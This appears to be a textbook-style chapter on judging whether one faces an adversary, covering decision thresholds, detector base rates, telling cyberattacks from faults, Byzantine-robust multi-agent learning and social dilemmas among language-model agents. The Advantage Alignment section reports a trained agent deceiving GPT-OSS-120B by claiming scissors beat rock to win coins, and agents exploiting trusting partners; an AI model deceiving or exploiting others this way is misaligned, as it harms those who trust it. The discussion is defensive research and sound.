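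## Judging whether one faces an adversary, and responding in proportion

Unless a system treats everyone as an enemy or everyone as a friend, it has to judge each situation on the evidence. How sure it should be before acting defensively depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

The problem of dividing protection between two sites gives a simple example. The defensive plan loses 55 to an attacker and 44 to a natural hazard, while the plan designed for the hazard loses 100 and 26. If q is the probability that the threat is an attacker, the expected losses are:

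Defensive plan: 55q + 44(1 − q) = 44 + 11q

Plan for chance: 100q + 26(1 − q) = 26 + 74q

These are equal when 63q = 18, which gives the threshold of 2/7 (about 29%) mentioned earlier. Above it, the defensive plan is better. The threshold also follows directly from the extra cost of each mistake, 18 for preparing for an attacker who isn't there and 45 for failing to prepare for one who is:

threshold = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed attack) = 18 / (18 + 45) = 2/7

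The defender should therefore act defensively even when an attack is less likely than not. Splitting the difference between the plans doesn't help:

| Probability of an attacker | Plan for chance | Halfway plan | Defensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.4 | 39.3 | 45.1 |
| 2/7 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 56.3 | 49.5 |

The halfway plan's expected loss is always the average of the other two plans' expected losses, so it can never beat both. A middle course is useful only if its expected loss is lower than that average, as the delivery robot's detour was when the chance of a thief was between about 8% and 62.5%.

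Another middle course is to find out more before choosing. In the two-site problem, a check that reveals the type of threat reduces the expected loss by 45q when q is below the threshold and by 18(1 − q) when it is above. The reduction is 2.3 when q is 5%, 12.9 at the threshold and 1.8 when q is 90%. Checks are therefore most valuable when q is near the threshold at which the defender would change plans.

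### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile events and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are hostile and set off 95 alarms, while 99,900 are harmless and set off 999. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore only about 9%, and the defender should keep following the plan for random events.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this problem to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson and argues that people still don't appreciate how low a false alarm rate has to be. In this example, the rate would have to fall to about 0.24% for a single alarm to justify the defensive plan. Some of the prompt-injection detectors described earlier flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs.

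A second detector with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. It flags about 90 of the 95 real attacks and 10 of the 999 false alarms, so two alarms mean about a 90% chance of an attack. In general:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of attacks flagged / share of harmless events flagged)

Each alarm here multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, but the second raises them much less if both detectors read the same faulty sensor. Suppose the second detector also goes off in half of the first one's false alarms. Two alarms then mean only about a 15% chance of an attack, still below the threshold.

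An attacker can also make detectors fail together. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, set four detectors to flag about 1% of normal readings from a power-system test facility. They then altered the readings slightly, using a fifth model to choose the alterations. Three detectors flagged 92–94% of the altered normal readings, and the fourth caught only 1% of attacks. An operator who treated the three agreeing alarms as independent evidence would have been misled. The attacker in this test could adjust all 128 measurements, more than most real intruders could, and Islam and Shihavuddin treat the result as an upper limit on the danger.

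### Telling attacks from faults

Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*. They found that a suspected attack may shut an industrial plant for hours, while a suspected fault usually leads to maintenance with the process still running. Yet 18 of the 19 interviewees had no way to tell an attack from a fault. In one example from a water-distribution testbed, a statistical detector could not distinguish a leak caused by an attack from a similar one caused by a fault.

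People also find it hard to judge whether they face an adversary. *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* notes that grid operators are less certain about attacks than about other disturbances because attackers try to deceive them. The paper tests whether machine learning can help.

Later results on grid data look excellent, but they are much weaker under realistic tests. Islam and Shihavuddin measured how well a detector separated attacks from natural events, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.50. The detector scored 0.905 when they chose the test readings at random, but almost half of those readings had a near-copy in the training data. When they tested it on whole files left out of the training data, it scored 0.594 and labelled most natural events as attacks.

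Attacks also made up 71% of that dataset. Suppose a detector trained on it gives an event a 90% chance of being an attack, and that this is correct for the dataset. In a grid where only 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 0.4%.

Other methods look for the route by which a disturbance entered. In the model used by Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, an attacker can interfere only through the commands sent to a machine, while a fault acts on the machine itself. In their example, an attack pushes two measured quantities in the ratio 3 to 2, and a fault pushes them in the ratio 2 to 5. The method estimates the disturbance and calculates:

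M = distance to the nearest possible attack − distance to the nearest possible fault

A positive M indicates a fault and a negative M an attack. A disturbance of (2, 5) matches a fault exactly and is about 3.05 away from the nearest attack, so M is about 3.05. The method correctly classified the one fault and the one attack that Roy and Dey simulated.

An attacker can defeat this test if some combination of commands produces exactly the same disturbance as a fault. That is impossible in the example, where the ratios differ, but an attacker who controls more of the machine's inputs may be able to do it. Roy and Dey's formula for such an attack gives the closest possible imitation, which isn't always exact.

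The test also identifies how a problem entered the system, but not whether anyone intended it. Roy and Dey count physical abuse as a cause of faults, so a vandal's hammer damage would count as a fault. A software bug that sent the wrong command would look like an attack.

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares records of the same reading at several points in a system that manages small power sources such as solar panels. If a device is faulty, the same abnormal value should appear in every record. If the value changes between the device and the control program, someone may have altered it on the way. The table shows four of the paper's five case studies.

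| What happened | Reading at the device | Reading in the network message and log | Later calculations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | As expected | Fault |
| False data in the message | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | Attack |
| Tampering with the program's memory | Normal | Normal | Unexpected change | Attack |
| Fault and a slightly altered message | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | As expected | Attack |

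In the last case, the attacker made a real fault look like an attack. The diagnosis is half right, since someone did tamper with the message, but the method looks for only one cause, so it misses the fault. Operators might search for an intruder while the fault kept doing damage. Roy and Dey's method would also be unreliable here, because it assumes that faults and attacks never happen together.

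Imitating a fault or ordinary readings makes an attacker's job harder. Ahmed and colleagues point out that if a tank's inlet valve fails, the flow sensor's reading changes too, but a broken flow sensor doesn't affect the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look like a valve failure therefore has to falsify the valve's status as well. Similarly, on the power grids that Islam and Shihavuddin simulated, the standard check for bad data flagged every alteration that was inconsistent with the physics of power flow, including random noise. But it flagged alterations that were consistent with the physics no more often than it flagged ordinary readings, so an attacker who knows the system well enough can evade the check.

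An attack that looks exactly like an ordinary fault can do only as much immediate damage as that fault would. SAO, the bandit algorithm that tests whether rewards look random, relies on a similar limit. The attacker can still repeat the attack, but then the number of faults becomes evidence. A plant that averages ten independent faults a year should have 20 or more in only about one year in 290. A year with 20 would be suspicious even if nobody could tell which faults were genuine.

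### Responding before the cause is clear

A system that is unsure which of two diagnoses is right can abstain. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models to recognise faults and attacks in a simulated small grid. In a test on live data, a model abstained unless its average confidence over one cycle of the current was at least 60%.

| Model | Accuracy in ordinary test | Share of live data classified | Accuracy on live faults and attacks it classified |
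|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | 99.9% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Extra trees | 99.7% | 10.8% | 100% |

The live data contained only three faults and two attacks, so the perfect scores are weak evidence. Abstaining is a proportionate response if the grid's ordinary protection can handle the event in the meantime, but an attacker might deliberately create events that the models can't classify. A careful diagnosis can also come too late, since the best neural network took about 60 milliseconds on average and protective relays need an answer within 50.

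Some responses work whether the cause is an attack or a fault. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents DeLorean, a system that identifies which of a vehicle's sensors an attacker is deceiving. It replaces their readings with estimates based on data from before the attack, and keeps using the other sensors. In tests with several sensors under attack, it had a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5%. Ignoring one sensor is much less disruptive than stopping the vehicle, so the system can do it on weaker evidence. Ignoring a sensor would often be the right response if it were broken, too.

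This approach needs enough good sensors to fall back on. Ahmed and colleagues likewise point out that duplicate sensors in a plant help only if the attacker hasn't reached them all.

### Teammates who may be hostile

The methods described so far separate diagnosis from response. An agent can also learn both together by training with others whose intentions it has to work out. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to teams in which one member may have broken down or come under an attacker's control.

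In a Bayesian game, each player has a hidden type, and the others form beliefs about it from what they see. Here, an agent's type θ is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is compromised. Chance sets the types at the start of each episode, and an adversary then chooses every action of a compromised agent. If H is what an agent has observed and V is the team's expected reward, the agents' policy π has to:

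maximise over π: Σ p(θ | H) · [the minimum over the adversary's policies of V], summed over all θ

Earlier methods used p(θ), the probability before the agent had observed anything, so they required a single compromise between cooperating well and resisting every possible traitor. With p(θ | H), which accounts for what the agent has observed, an agent can cooperate closely with teammates who have behaved well and protect itself from one who hasn't.

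The matrix game from the section on cooperation shows the benefit of learning about a partner before deciding whether to trust it. Trusting a partner scores 0.5 on average if the partner is rational and −1 if it is a saboteur, while working alone scores 0.3 with a rational partner and 0.2 with a saboteur. Suppose 5% of partners are saboteurs. An agent that can't learn about its partner should always trust, for an average of 0.425. Now suppose the agent first observes its partner in another task, where 90% of saboteurs and 10% of other partners obstruct it. A partner that obstructs has a 32% chance of being a saboteur. If the agent works alone after seeing obstruction and trusts otherwise, its average rises to 0.46.

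Li and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate teammates' types from past observations. The researchers knew the true types during training, but the finished agents had to rely on the network's estimates. They tested the agents in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a battle in the video game StarCraft II.

Against an adversary trained to defeat them, the agents did about as well as agents that knew the true types. They also cooperated about as well as ordinary agents when no agent was compromised. They scored about 25% higher than the alternatives in StarCraft and 6% higher in the other two tasks, averaged over many kinds of disturbance, including teammates that acted at random.

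The battles show how a traitor can exploit trust. In one, a compromised unit moved forward, and two injured units that lacked beliefs retreated as if it were coming to protect them. This exposed a third, badly injured unit, which the enemy destroyed.

The method gives broken and hostile teammates the same type, so it treats a broken teammate as hostile. That is reasonable in a short battle, but a robot team might do better to help a broken member and isolate a hostile one. Li and colleagues also assume that there is only one attacker and that types stay fixed during an episode. An attacker who took over a trusted teammate halfway through, or controlled two at once, would violate these assumptions.

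### Rewarding cooperation and answering greed

Most other agents are neither loyal teammates nor enemies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies language models in three repeated social dilemmas. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take.

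If both tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each earns an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for everything, they share the coins equally and each earns an average of 27.5.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each agent to increase its own reward and treat the other agent as part of the environment. This led to greedy play in all three games with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands truthfully but proposed to take all the coins.

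Advantage Alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out for a player than that player could otherwise have expected. Let A¹ be the learning agent's advantage and A² the other player's. Ordinary training reinforces the action at time t in proportion to A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses:

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ, summed over all earlier times k

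Here, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ gives older events less weight. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done well and negative if it has done badly. After good rounds, training therefore reinforces actions that benefit the other player, and after bad rounds, actions that harm them.

Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 2 for the other player. If the factor multiplying A²ₜ is 0.5, the total is 0.5 and training encourages the action. If the factor is −0.5, the total is −1.5 and training discourages it. The method needs the other player's rewards only during training.

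The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained the cooperative agents to maximise the two players' total reward.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
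| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents mostly cooperated with cooperators and protected themselves against greedy agents. A greedy agent does slightly better than they do against either of these fixed opponents, so their strength is their effect on opponents that can change their behavior. An opponent of an Advantage Alignment agent earns 30.0 by being greedy, 37.1 by always cooperating and 41.6 by using the same conditional policy.

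Piche and colleagues confirmed this by training new agents to do as well as possible against fixed opponents. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, the new agent learned to exploit its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and gave up coins. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs still produced greedy agents. The successful results come only from Qwen-2.5 models in two-player games, and training failed when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3.

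### Working out who the other player is

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) achieved cooperation without a special update rule. They trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of player it faced.

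The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They ended up defecting when they trained only against another learning agent. They also defected when they trained with the full variety of players but knew at the start who each one was, so perfect detection reduced cooperation in this experiment.

Weis and colleagues explain the result by training agents in stages. An agent that meets many unknown players learns to identify each one's strategy during the game and choose the best reply. This flexibility lets other agents extort it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), an extortionist could cooperate 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates, and never after its opponent defects. The opponent's best reply is to keep cooperating, which earns it 1.8 per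 round instead of 1, while the extortionist earns 3.8.

When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned extortion, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthened the cooperation. An agent that already knows who it is facing doesn't need to learn during the game, so others can't influence it in this way.

Variety didn't have the same effect in Piche and colleagues' experiments, where agents trained against earlier versions of themselves still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. Earlier versions of one learner probably differ from one another much less than randomly chosen strategies do. Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma, so it isn't clear how much variety a language model would need in a game like Trust-and-Split.

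### Mistaken accusations

A partner treated as an adversary may retaliate. Suppose two robots play the same prisoner's dilemma, and each copies the other's last move. If one robot mistakes a jammed gate for a defection, it defects in the next round. The other then defects in the round after that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. Their average reward falls from 3 to 2.5. A second mistake can leave both defecting every time, which reduces their average reward to 1.

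Forgiveness limits this damage. If each robot overlooks one defection in four, a single mistake leads to an average of three retaliations before cooperation resumes. Always defecting against such a robot still earns less than cooperating, 2 per round compared with 3. But if the robot overlooks more than one defection in three, an opponent can earn more by alternating between cooperating and defecting. Piche and colleagues' agents can forgive too. In one game, an agent answered a greedy proposal with one of its own, then cooperated again once its opponent did.

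A system should also require more evidence when there is a risk of retaliation. If a false accusation in the two-site problem led to a further loss of 20 in goodwill, the threshold would rise from 18/63 (about 29%) to 38/83 (about 46%). A system can reduce this loss by choosing defences that don't harm an innocent partner, such as keeping a greater distance.

### Partners who earn trust in order to abuse it

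Any policy that responds to evidence gives others a reason to manipulate the evidence. They can use extortion, or they can behave well while little is at stake and defect once the stakes rise. Suppose the robots play ten rounds, and the payoffs in the last are ten times as large. A partner that cooperates throughout earns 57. One that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last earns 77, leaving the other robot with 27. Nine rounds of cooperation are weak evidence about the tenth if both kinds of partner would cooperate until then. The other robot also has no later round in which to retaliate.

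A conditional policy can also exploit people who trust it. In the version of the coin game without messages, where players divide hats, books and balls, Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 against unconditional cooperators, who earned 103. The agents had learned to cooperate when it benefited them, which can differ from treating a partner fairly.

Limits that don't depend on the system's judgement can reduce the harm from misplaced trust. A delivery robot might let a regular customer collect a sandwich without a code, but still require one for a laptop. A thief who ordered sandwiches for a month to build up a good record still couldn't get a laptop without the code.
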